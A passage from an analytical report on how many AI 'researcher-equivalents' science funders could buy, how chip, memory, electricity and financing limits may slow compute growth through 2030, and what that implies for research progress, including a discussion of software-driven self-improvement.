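| $3.60 (benchmark tasks) | 656,000 | 122,000 | 53 million |
| $48 (same as a postdoc) | 49,000 | 9,100 | 4 million |
| $450 (OpenAI's survey) | 5,200 | 970 | 420,000 |

The last column is an upper limit that funders could not reach soon. A tenth of world R&D spending is $380 billion, more than three times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, so spending that much on AI labour would push prices up.

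NIH would also have to take its $4.72 billion from something else. At $48 an hour, the money would buy no more work from AI than from postdocs, and at $450 an hour it would buy about a tenth as much. In biology, the money might come from the materials and instruments that scientists need to test the AI's ideas.

The numbers grow quickly if costs keep falling. In continuous rates,

$$g_N = g_s + g_B - g_c$$

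where $g_c$ is negative while AI gets cheaper. With a flat budget and a constant share, the first two terms are zero, and all the growth comes from the third. The table starts with NIH at $48 an hour and has the cost fall threefold a year, about the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues found at a fixed test score.

| Year | Cost falls threefold every year | Cost stops falling after two years |
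|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| 1 | 148,000 | 148,000 |
| 2 | 443,000 | 443,000 |
| 3 | 1.3 million | 443,000 |
| 5 | 12 million | 443,000 |

Once costs stop falling, NIH can add AI researchers only by spending more on them. A 0.9% budget increase, like the one for 2026, would pay for 0.9% more AI researchers. Spending the entire budget on inference would give one more tenfold increase, about as much as two years of falling costs would give, but would leave nothing for people or equipment.

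The starting cost matters less than how fast it falls. At $450 an hour, NIH could initially buy only 5,200 researcher-equivalents, but if the cost fell to a third each year, it could buy 47,000 after two years.

However, the threefold rate applies to work of fixed difficulty. On METR's tasks, the hardest work AI can do has stayed at around 3% of the human cost, so a funder that always buys such work may pay about the same per hour every year. Better models would then let the funder buy harder work, but not more hours.

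Steady progress requires much slower growth than the table shows. Suppose AI supplies 10% of a funder's research effort and the number of people stays constant. For total effort to grow 5% in the first year, AI effort must grow by half, so on a flat budget the cost per unit of AI effort must fall by a third. As AI's share of the effort rises, the required fall shrinks toward 5% a year. Where experiments or human tasks limit the speed of research, even a much larger fall would not be enough.

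### Why funders cannot move the money quickly

Funders commit most of their budgets years ahead. If grants last four years, about three quarters of each year's money goes to projects already under way, and moving 10% of the total budget to inference would take 40% of the money for new grants. Laboratories also commit money to staff in advance, so a professor who has promised a postdoc three years of pay cannot spend that money on inference until the contract ends.

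Grants can usually pay for computing that a project needs, but applicants have to estimate the cost before they start, often by a year or more. AI use changes too fast to estimate that far ahead. If a scientist had budgeted to use as much AI for a year as OpenAI's median researcher did in August, the money would have run out after 55 working days at the October level.

Universities charge grants for overheads, a percentage of most direct costs that pays for buildings and administration. At a rate of 50%, $132,000 of inference takes $198,000 from the grant. US federal rules exempt large equipment from this charge, so a laboratory may pay overheads on tokens but not on a server that runs an open-weight model. This favours buying hardware, even if it would often sit idle. Congress kept protections for overhead payments in its 2026 budget, according to Harvard's *Congress Moves to Finalize FY26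 Appropriations* (2026).

Congress also sets science budgets one year at a time, and often late. In early December 2026, US agencies were still running on stopgap funding set to expire on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Even approved money can arrive late. Legis1 reports that NIH committed $8 billion less between February and June 2025 than in the same months of 2024, but caught up by the end of the fiscal year. A university that doesn't know when its grant will arrive cannot easily sign a long contract for guaranteed computing capacity.

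In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is about 9% of the combined NIH and NSF budgets, close to the 10% shift in the example. But the money will come from the existing budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, in a year when total federal research funding is due to fall. It will also pay for datasets and research facilities, so only part of it can buy inference. In Britain, the public funder UKRI has opened a call for projects that combine AI with expertise in other sciences.

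At least one funder has become stricter about AI use. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open internet software, used to allow moderate, documented use of AI (NLnet 2026). It then received what its strategy director called "an avalanche of additional proposals lacking maturity and relevance". Since October, applicants may not use AI to write proposals, except for accessibility, and funded projects may use it only in a "read-only" way. That seems to rule out agents that write code, however cheap they become. NLnet says the policy is a practical measure for its own field, not a recommendation to other funders.

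### Whether companies and donors will pay instead

Public funders may not need to buy much AI labour if companies buy it. Business paid for 75% of US R&D in 2023, or about $700 billion, which is 15 times NIH's budget. But two thirds of US R&D is experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products and processes. Basic research gets 15% of R&D spending in the United States and 7% in China. Companies have less reason to pay for basic research because competitors can often use the results for free.

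Philanthropy is too small to fill the gap. In 2024, business and the federal government paid for about 93% of US R&D. Charities, universities, and state and local governments paid for the rest.

AI developers are giving researchers some free access to their models. OpenAI launched a free plan for academics in July 2026 and received more than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 seats, but had only 10,000 to give. It planned to choose the recipients by lottery, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). In November it raised its eventual target from 100,000 researchers to 200,000 but reduced the number of collaborators each grant covers from four to two, according to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*.

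Constantin's *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* (2026) argues that cheaper inference makes the offer possible. InternetUA's *OpenAI безкоштовно відкриє доступ до ШІ для 100 тисяч науковців* (2026) reports that the plan is part of more than $250 million that OpenAI is putting into science. If $250 million were split evenly among 200,000 researchers, each would get $1,250, about two days of inference for OpenAI's own median researcher in August.

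So far, scientists on the free plan seem to use the AI more as an assistant than as extra staff. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 of them, about 275 each. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer, so the help also took some of their time.

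Donors also decide which sciences to support. Until August 2026, Anthropic's free credits went mostly to biology, though the company has since invited other fields to apply. In a post titled *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, the philosopher of science O'Connor (2026) asks what the social sciences might lose by accepting $200 million from Anthropic. The conflict of interest is clearest in research on the effects of AI, where the company would be paying for studies of its own products.

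Private funders are least likely to support research that takes decades and has no paying customer, such as monitoring wildlife or developing treatments for diseases that mainly affect poor countries. Public funders would have to buy the AI labour for this work from the same budgets that pay for its field stations and clinics.

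## Forecasts of limits from chips, electricity and capital

The supply of AI research labour can grow only as fast as companies can buy chips and power them. Memory for those chips is already scarce. Analysts expect spending to fall behind the current growth trend in 2027, and US electricity supply could fall behind in 2028.

### What 2.5-fold growth would cost

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the yearly gain in computing per dollar at 1.35-fold. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, found that the computing per watt of AI chips rose 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. If compute is to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, yearly spending and total power must grow by factors of

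$$\frac{2.5}{1.35} \approx 1.85 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2.5}{1.28} \approx 1.95$$

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI, which pays for chips and data centres, to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, or almost 1% of world output. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2025 for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide needed about 17.5 GW.

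The table assumes that AI spending is 0.9% of world output in 2026 and that output grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. It also assumes that the world generated 3,500 GW of electricity on average in 2025 and that generation grows 3% a year.

| Year | AI spending | Share of world output | AI power at year's end | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 0.9% | 34 GW | 0.9% |
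| 2027 | $1.9 trillion | 1.6% | 67 GW | 1.8% |
| 2028 | $3.4 trillion | 2.8% | 130 GW | 3.4% |
| 2029 | $6.4 trillion | 4.9% | 255 GW | 6.5% |
| 2030 | $11.8 trillion | 8.7% | 500 GW | 12% |
| 2031 | $21.8 trillion | 15% | 970 GW | 23% |

Spending would pass 2% of world output in 2028, 5% in 2030 and 10% in 2031. Electricity would pass the same shares in 2028, 2029 and 2030, though actual use would be somewhat lower because chips do not draw full power all the time.

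Errors in the starting figures make little difference to the dates. If AI spending in 2026 were half the assumed amount, it would pass each threshold about 15 months later. If AI used 10 GW at the end of 2025 instead of 17.5 GW, the electricity limits would arrive ten months later.

### Memory, packaging and wafers

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, prints processors on silicon wafers. It then packages them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data very quickly. A shortage of wafers, packaging or memory limits the number of finished chips.

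In 2024 Epoch AI expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to be the tightest limits on chip production. TSMC planned to increase its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026. SK Hynix, the leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, expected demand for it to grow 60% a year, while an analyst firm expected production to grow 45% a year.

Those rates are far below 2.5-fold, and better chip designs do little to close the gap for memory. Nvidia's GB200 has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100 and 2.3 times its memory, so it has about 93% as much memory per unit of compute. Memory supply therefore has to grow almost as fast as compute.

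Manufacturers have increased the supply of memory for AI partly by switching production from the ordinary memory used in phones and computers. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). If all of that half goes to AI, switching the rest to AI would only double AI's supply, enough for nine months of growth at the current pace. Further growth would need new factories, which take years to build and equip, or memory that stores more per wafer.

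The chip maker TSMC announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

Shortages also raise the cost of compute. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If higher prices stopped computing power per dollar from improving, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year. It would pass 2% of world output in 2027, 5% in 2028 and 10% in 2029.

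Memory also limits how many agents can run. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models. Running all day, they would supply about 100 to 510 million agent-workdays each day. OpenAI's staff survey implies that 8.5 agent-workdays supply one researcher-equivalent, so these agents would supply 12 to 60 million researcher-equivalents if they all did research. The same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open-weight models.

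Wafers should become a limit later. In 2024, two million H100s would have used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for one of its advanced processes. AI companies can also outbid other customers, as Apple did in 2023 when it took about 90% of TSMC's newest process. But Epoch AI expected advanced wafer output to grow only 5% to 20% a year, so AI cannot keep increasing its share for long. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects processors and memory to be the main limits by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview.

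### Electricity

Power costs much less than the chips that use it. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that building and running enough gas plant capacity to power one H100 would cost at most $6,000, compared with about $30,000 for the chip. It expected the cost of power to reach 40% of the cost of chips by 2030, because computing per dollar was improving faster than computing per watt. AI companies could afford that, and could pay well above the usual price to get electricity sooner.

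The harder problem is time. Companies can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but transformers can take two years to arrive. New power plants in the United States recently waited five years on average to connect to the grid, and transmission lines take about ten years to complete.

Data-centre developers avoid some of these delays by generating power on site or buying it from a plant next door. Amazon, for example, signed a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania data centre. Two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 megawatts, arguing that the arrangement avoided shared grid costs.

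Developers have so far found power for increasingly large sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site in September 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts. If that trend continues, the record will pass 5,000 megawatts in late 2028.

National supply may become a limit at about the same time. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the same share of the 17.5 GW was there, US data centres had 12.6 GW for AI at the end of 2025. To keep up with 2.5-fold growth in compute, they would have to add:

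| Year | New US power for AI | Total as a share of 2023 US generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12 GW | 5% |
| 2027 | 24 GW | 10% |
| 2028 | 46 GW | 20% |
| 2029 | 89 GW | 38% |

Between 2000 and 2010 the United States added an average of 25 GW of gas plants a year. Patel expects it to add about 20 GW a year from gas plants, nuclear restarts and grid upgrades, and says that power "will not be a problem". Adding 20 GW a year would be nearly enough for the trend through 2027, but less than half of what the trend requires in 2028.

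If the United States could add 25 GW of power a year for AI from 2028, and chips kept becoming 1.28 times as efficient each year, US compute would grow about 1.9-fold in 2028 and 1.7-fold in 2029. Companies could make up some of the shortfall by building abroad or by using power more flexibly. Many existing power plants also have spare capacity outside peak hours.

China seems to face a tighter limit on chips. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

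### Cash flow and borrowing

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is almost exactly the 1.85-fold growth the trend requires. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

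Forecasts for 2027 fall short of the trend. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion, about 37% more than in 2026. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, analysts expect the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) to spend $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030.

Analysts' forecasts have been much too low before. Their estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Supply shortages may also cause part of the expected slowdown. Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, while its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

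The companies used to pay for most of this spending from the cash their businesses generated. But Epoch AI found that capital spending by five of them, including Oracle, was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. It projected that their combined capital spending would exceed their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, was projected to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027.

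Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) sooner, in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's was also negative that quarter. A European fine and an inventory purchase contributed to Alphabet's deficit. The four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months fell to $62 billion, from $209 billion a year earlier.

The gap would grow quickly if spending kept up with the trend. Suppose the five companies' spending and cash flow are both $750 billion in 2026:

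| Year | Spending, growing 1.85-fold | Cash flow, growing 1.23-fold | Gap to finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.4 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.7 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $3.4 trillion |

These gaps are large compared with the bond market. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That implies total issuance of about $3.8 trillion a year. The gap would equal 12% of that total in 2027, 38% in 2028 and 88% in 2029. FactSet (2026) reports that companies are also increasingly selling shares and leasing data centres, but investors would still have to accept a far larger share of AI in their portfolios.

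In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. The Bank put hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, counting leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Google alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. Such commitments make a sudden stop less likely in the short run, because companies cannot easily cancel them, but would make one more damaging.

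### How lenders finance AI developers

AI developers are increasing their spending even faster than the hyperscalers are. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's 2026 budget is $50 billion. If both companies stayed on trend, they would together spend about $1.1 trillion a year on compute by 2028.

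AI developers rent most of their chips, so someone else has to pay for them first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue when it announced the project. A separate company borrows $34.5 billion to buy Google TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent.

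Broadcom, which makes the TPUs, guarantees most of that debt. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on $4.5 billion without a guarantee. In a default, they would also recover the unguaranteed money after the guaranteed debt. Google supports the data-centre loans in a similar way. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute.

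That seems right for 2026, but the arrangement may be hard to repeat on a much larger scale. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW by 2028. The first deal covers a little over 1 GW, and Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on it. Similar guarantees for 20 GW would come to almost $600 billion. They would also be least reliable when lenders needed them, because a fall in demand for AI that left Anthropic unable to pay would reduce Broadcom's sales too.

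### Can AI revenue lift the limits?

Optimists argue that AI revenue will pay for removing the other limits. Customers who earn more from AI can pay more for compute, which lets cloud companies outbid phone makers for memory and pay for their own power plants. Higher prices also encourage suppliers to add capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and phone shipments to fall about 14%, so AI companies are already taking memory from other buyers.

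Revenue has grown fast enough to take this argument seriously. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and by August it and OpenAI together had $105 billion. If their combined revenue grew sixfold a year, it would match the AI spending in the first table by mid-2028. If it tripled every year, it would not catch up until 2031, when it would have to be about $17 trillion. (Other companies also earn money from AI, and data centres last for years, so revenue does not need to match spending in the same year.)

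On either path, AI revenue would soon have to reach several percent of world output. Epoch AI concludes that growth could be sustained on this scale only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. More efficient models could reduce the need for chips, and Meta expects its model Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But efficiency raises revenue only if customers use enough extra AI to make up for lower prices.

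Lenders and shareholders could stop funding growth in computing power before it reaches any physical limit. They decide based on expected profits, so they could withdraw while demand was still growing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend. The Information's summary of a panel with cloud executives describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck.

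Big Tech share prices moved in different directions in October. Alphabet's fell almost 13% in a day, erasing $500 billion of market value, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's fell about 7%, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. Alphabet's fall is weak evidence that investors want less AI spending, because they were also worried about slower growth in Google's search business. Amazon and Google both said they would spend considerably more in 2027.

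### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast so far

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as it estimated for GPT-4. It expected power to be the first limit and chip production the second.

Chip supply is ahead of what that forecast required. Such a run would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one company could get at most a fifth of production, and so estimated that the world would need about 100 million. Suppliers had sold 20 million by the end of 2025, and the total would reach 100 million in late 2027 if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

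OpenAI alone might have almost enough by then. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, and its chips become 1.28 times as efficient each year, it would have about 18 million H100-equivalents. But it would have to use nearly all of them for one run, leaving few for customers or experiments.

Power has also grown at least roughly as fast as Epoch AI expected. It projected that US capacity for AI would rise from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW by 2030, which would mean 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. The estimate from OpenAI's figures is 12.6 GW. In another study, Epoch AI used a lower US baseline of 5 GW, assuming the country had half the world's AI capacity, so the lead over the forecast is uncertain.

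Epoch AI's ordering of the limits looks less accurate. The clearest shortage in 2026 is in memory, and developers have found ways to build data centers before the grid can supply them. Epoch AI also left out whether companies would be willing to pay, which matters more now than it did in 2024. It warned that development on this scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hyperscalers now spend that much every year.

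### When growth would slow and when the stock would shrink

No forecast gives exact dates for all the limits, but the calculations above suggest an order:

| Limit | When it could hold growth below 2.5-fold | What would ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and packaging | 2026 to 2027 | New factories, or taking supply from phones and computers |
| Capital | 2027 to 2029 | Faster growth in AI revenue, or more willing lenders |
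| US electricity | About 2028 | On-site generation, or building abroad |
| Advanced wafers | About 2030 | Taking capacity from other chips, then new factories |

Forecasts of when capital will become a limit are the least certain because they depend on what investors believe. The limits also affect each other. A memory shortage makes each chip more expensive, which brings the capital limit closer, while a fall in borrowing would leave more time to build power plants.

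Suppose the stock reaches 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, all AI spending then levels off in line with the analysts' forecasts for hyperscalers, and computing per dollar keeps improving 1.35-fold a year:

| End of year | Stock at 2.5-fold growth | Stock if spending follows forecasts | Growth over the year, if spending follows forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 125 million | 107 million | 2.1-fold |
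| 2028 | 313 million | 192 million | 1.8-fold |
| 2029 | 781 million | 296 million | 1.5-fold |
| 2030 | 1,950 million | 450 million | 1.5-fold |

By 2030 the world would have less than a quarter of the compute that the trend implies, but still nine times as much as at the end of 2026.

The stock of chips would shrink only if companies retired chips faster than they bought new ones. Google says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. If every company stopped buying chips at the end of 2027 and retired them after six years, only those bought before 2025, about 6% of the stock, would be gone by the end of 2030. The large losses would start in 2031 and 2032, when companies retired the chips they bought in 2025 and 2026.

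Owners would also have little reason to switch chips off early. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW data centre costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, or about 11 cents an hour for each H100-equivalent. That is less than 5% of the $2.50 hourly rate used in *TasteVal*. If demand from businesses collapsed, bankrupt owners would probably sell their data centres, and the buyers could rent out the chips far more cheaply and still cover running costs. Scientists with fixed budgets might then be able to afford more AI labour than during the boom.

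## Projections: can compute growth keep research effort growing exponentially?

A rough count of the AI researchers available to science needs three numbers: how many tokens the world's chips can write, how many tokens an hour of research takes, and what share of the tokens scientists use. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could write about 6 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, with requests of medium length. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used up to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work. Scientists probably account for about 1% of commercial use. Together these give

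$$\frac{6\times10^{9} \times 3600}{10^{6}} \approx 22 \text{ million workers}, \qquad 1\% \text{ of which is about } 220{,}000$$

These AI workers run 24 hours a day, so 220,000 of them work as many hours as about 650,000 people working eight-hour days. The world has roughly ten million human researchers. *How many people in the world do research and development?* quotes a UNESCO figure of 7.8 million for 2013 but describes it as an undercount because it covers only the G20 countries.

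Each of the three inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten:

| Error | AI workers in science |
|---|---|
| None | 220,000 |
| One input is off tenfold | 22,000 to 2.2 million |
| All three are off tenfold, independently | About 4,000 to 12 million |
| All three are off tenfold in the same direction | 220 to 220 million |

The third row assumes that the errors partly cancel, which leaves a typical combined error of about 54-fold.

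The count of 650,000 researcher-equivalents also depends on the assumption that AI is as useful in research as it is on benchmarks. OpenAI's staff survey implied a cost of $450 for each hour of human work replaced, 125 times the benchmark figure of $3.60. Dividing the count by 125 gives about 5,000 researcher-equivalents.

### Three cases

Suppose AI starts with 100,000 researcher-equivalents, between the 5,000 and the 650,000, and that ten million human researchers increase by 4% a year. AI labour at first grows eightfold a year. That combines 2.5-fold growth in compute, Epoch AI's estimate for new chips, with the 3.2-fold gain in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues found. After three years, one of three things happens:

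- **Growth continues** at eightfold a year.
- **Chips slow**, so that compute grows 1.35-fold a year, about what level spending would buy in the long run. Efficiency still rises 3.2-fold.
- **Everything slows**, so that compute and efficiency each grow 3% a year, roughly as fast as the world economy.

If AI and human work simply add together, total effort in millions of researchers is:

| End of year | Humans alone | Growth continues | Chips slow | Everything slows |
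|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 421 | 233 | 66 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 3,290 | 968 | 70 |
| 10 | 14.8 | 107,000,000 | 1,440,000 | 92 |

AI labour grows eightfold in the first year, but total effort grows only 11%. A year earlier, the same eightfold growth would have raised growth in total effort from 4% to 4.9%. AI labour overtakes human labour during the third year, when total effort grows 3.6-fold. By the fifth year, if nothing slows, total effort grows almost as fast as AI labour.

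A different starting figure would change the dates more than the pattern. If computing power grows eightfold a year, starting with a tenth as many AI researchers delays each projected date by about 13 months. Research could also use a larger share of the chips, but going from 1% to 100% would add only a one-time hundredfold gain, equal to about 27 months of growth at that rate.

The ten-year figure for continued growth is not a realistic forecast. Sustaining growth that long would take about 9,500 times as much compute, and electricity and capital would probably limit it long before then.

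A slowdown in chips alone is more plausible, but this case assumes that efficiency can keep rising without growth in chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. One explanation is that algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. In the extreme version, a better algorithm helps only while developers have enough training compute to use it, so better algorithms eventually stop raising ability once compute stops growing. Another explanation is that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more chips. In that case, they could look for different methods if chips became scarce.

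### Duplicated work and tasks only people can do

The totals are smaller if some research tasks still need people. If AI can do half of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, total effort in the fifth year, in millions of researchers, would be:

| Case | AI and human work simply add | Half of the tasks need people |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 3,290 | 69 |
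| Chips slow | 968 | 66 |
| Everything slows | 70 | 44 |

If AI cannot do half of the tasks, continued compute growth gives 3.4 times as much AI labour as a slowdown in chips would, but only 5% more research effort. If people's share of the work instead fell across science as fast as it did at Anthropic in 2026, the ceiling on research effort would rise by a factor of 1.8 to 4.7 a year, depending on how easily other work can replace the human tasks. Most sciences will probably automate more slowly than an AI company.

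Duplicated work reduces the gain further. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the rise from 10.1 to 69 million makes progress about 4.2 times as fast instead of 6.8 times. Without human-only tasks, the rise to 3,290 million would make progress 77 times as fast.

### Why a jump in effort wears off

A thousandfold rise in research effort equals about 140 years of growth at 5% a year. But if effort then stops growing, progress slows again, because each discovery still makes the next one harder.

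The law of motion for research shows how quickly this happens. Suppose effort multiplies by $J$ overnight and then stays constant. If $g_0$ is the old rate of progress, the rate after $t$ years is

$$g(t) = \frac{J^{\lambda} g_0}{1 + \beta J^{\lambda} g_0\, t}$$

Steady progress used to need 5% more effort a year, so $\beta g_0$ equals $0.05\lambda$. With $J = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.75$:

| Years after the jump | Pace of progress, compared with before | Total progress, in years at the old pace |
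|---|---|---|
| 0 | 178 times | 0 |
| 1 | 23 times | 54 |
| 5 | 5.2 times | 94 |
| 10 | 2.6 times | 112 |
| 26.5 | The same | 138 |

After 26.5 years, progress is back at its old pace and still slowing. Making 54 years of progress in the first year is unrealistic, since the equation leaves out the time experiments take, but the total does not depend on speed. With more duplication, the same 138 years of progress would take longer, at 39 years if $\lambda$ is 0.5 compared with 20 if it is 1.

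Effort would have to grow ten times as fast as before, or 50% a year, to keep progress at ten times its old pace. If everything slows after the third year, total effort grows by less than 6% a year. That is enough to sustain roughly the old pace of progress, but the extra speed from the first three years gradually disappears.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten-year projections

MacAskill and Moorhouse project that AI research effort could grow $10^{11}$-fold in ten years even if AI does not speed up its own development. They multiply a 10,000-fold rise in training compute, a 1,000-fold gain in training algorithms and a 10,000-fold rise in inference compute. They also consider the ten years after AI research effort matches that of humans:

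| Scenario | Growth in AI research effort per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Next decade, no software feedback | At least 12-fold | $10^{11}$ |
| Next decade, with software feedback | 40- to 50-fold | $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| After parity, conservative | 5-fold | $10^{7}$ |
| After parity, aggressive | 25-fold | $10^{14}$ |

In the conservative scenario, training compute stops growing, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and inference compute doubles each year.

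They then ask how much effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Making progress ten times as fast takes a 21.5-fold jump in effort, because $21.5^{0.75}$ is about 10. Keeping it that fast takes 40% growth a year, ten times the 4% they assume for human researchers. Over ten years,

$$21.5 \times 1.4^{10} \approx 620$$

If effort instead grows steadily from the start, it has to roughly double every year. The three cases above add AI and human work together. Total effort passes 620 times its starting level in the sixth year if growth continues, and in the seventh if only chips slow. If everything slows, it reaches nine times its starting level in ten years.

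By their calculation, even the conservative scenario would produce more than 300 years of progress in ten years. The exact exponent matters less than it seems to. At the old 4% growth rate, research effort would take about 400 years to rise $10^7$-fold and about 630 years to rise $10^{11}$-fold, so a 10,000-fold difference in effort corresponds to only about 230 years of progress.

The projections also count each gain in training as an equal gain in research labour. The less favourable rule in their notes implies that a $10^7$-fold gain in effective training compute would cut the cost of running a model by only about 3,200-fold. Under that rule, the projection of $10^{11}$ would fall to about $3 \times 10^7$ and the conservative projection of $10^7$ would fall to $10^5$, both still far above 620.

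The assumption that research effort is mostly thinking is more important. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that experiments, equipment and physical labour will slow progress. But they argue that average progress across all fields could still rise tenfold if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy sciences advanced quickly enough, and that abundant AI labour could design far better experiments. The first argument works only if progress in those fields can make up for slow progress elsewhere, and advances in mathematics would not replace advances in medicine for someone who is ill.

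Their result also depends on how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If progress grows with the logarithm of research effort, as in Trammell's alternative, and ideas also get harder to find, a century of progress in a decade might not be achievable.

### Can better software keep the growth going?

If the supply of chips stops growing, AI researchers might still increase their own numbers by making AI more efficient. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this possibility in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

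In a simple example, one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (6, then 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. At that rate, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so in reality some physical limit would stop the growth first.

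The outcome depends on $r$, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. Eth and Davidson estimate it at 1 to 4 from past data. Studies of image recognition gave 1.4. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%, which gives 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more and more chips for experiments and these AIs would not. This reduction is a rough guess, as are their upward adjustments for improvements missing from the data, so the range does not strongly favour either outcome.

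Software could improve dramatically even in a fizzle. If $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. An explosion would also end eventually, because there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do. Either way, better software gives science a jump in research effort, though the jump would be larger in an explosion.

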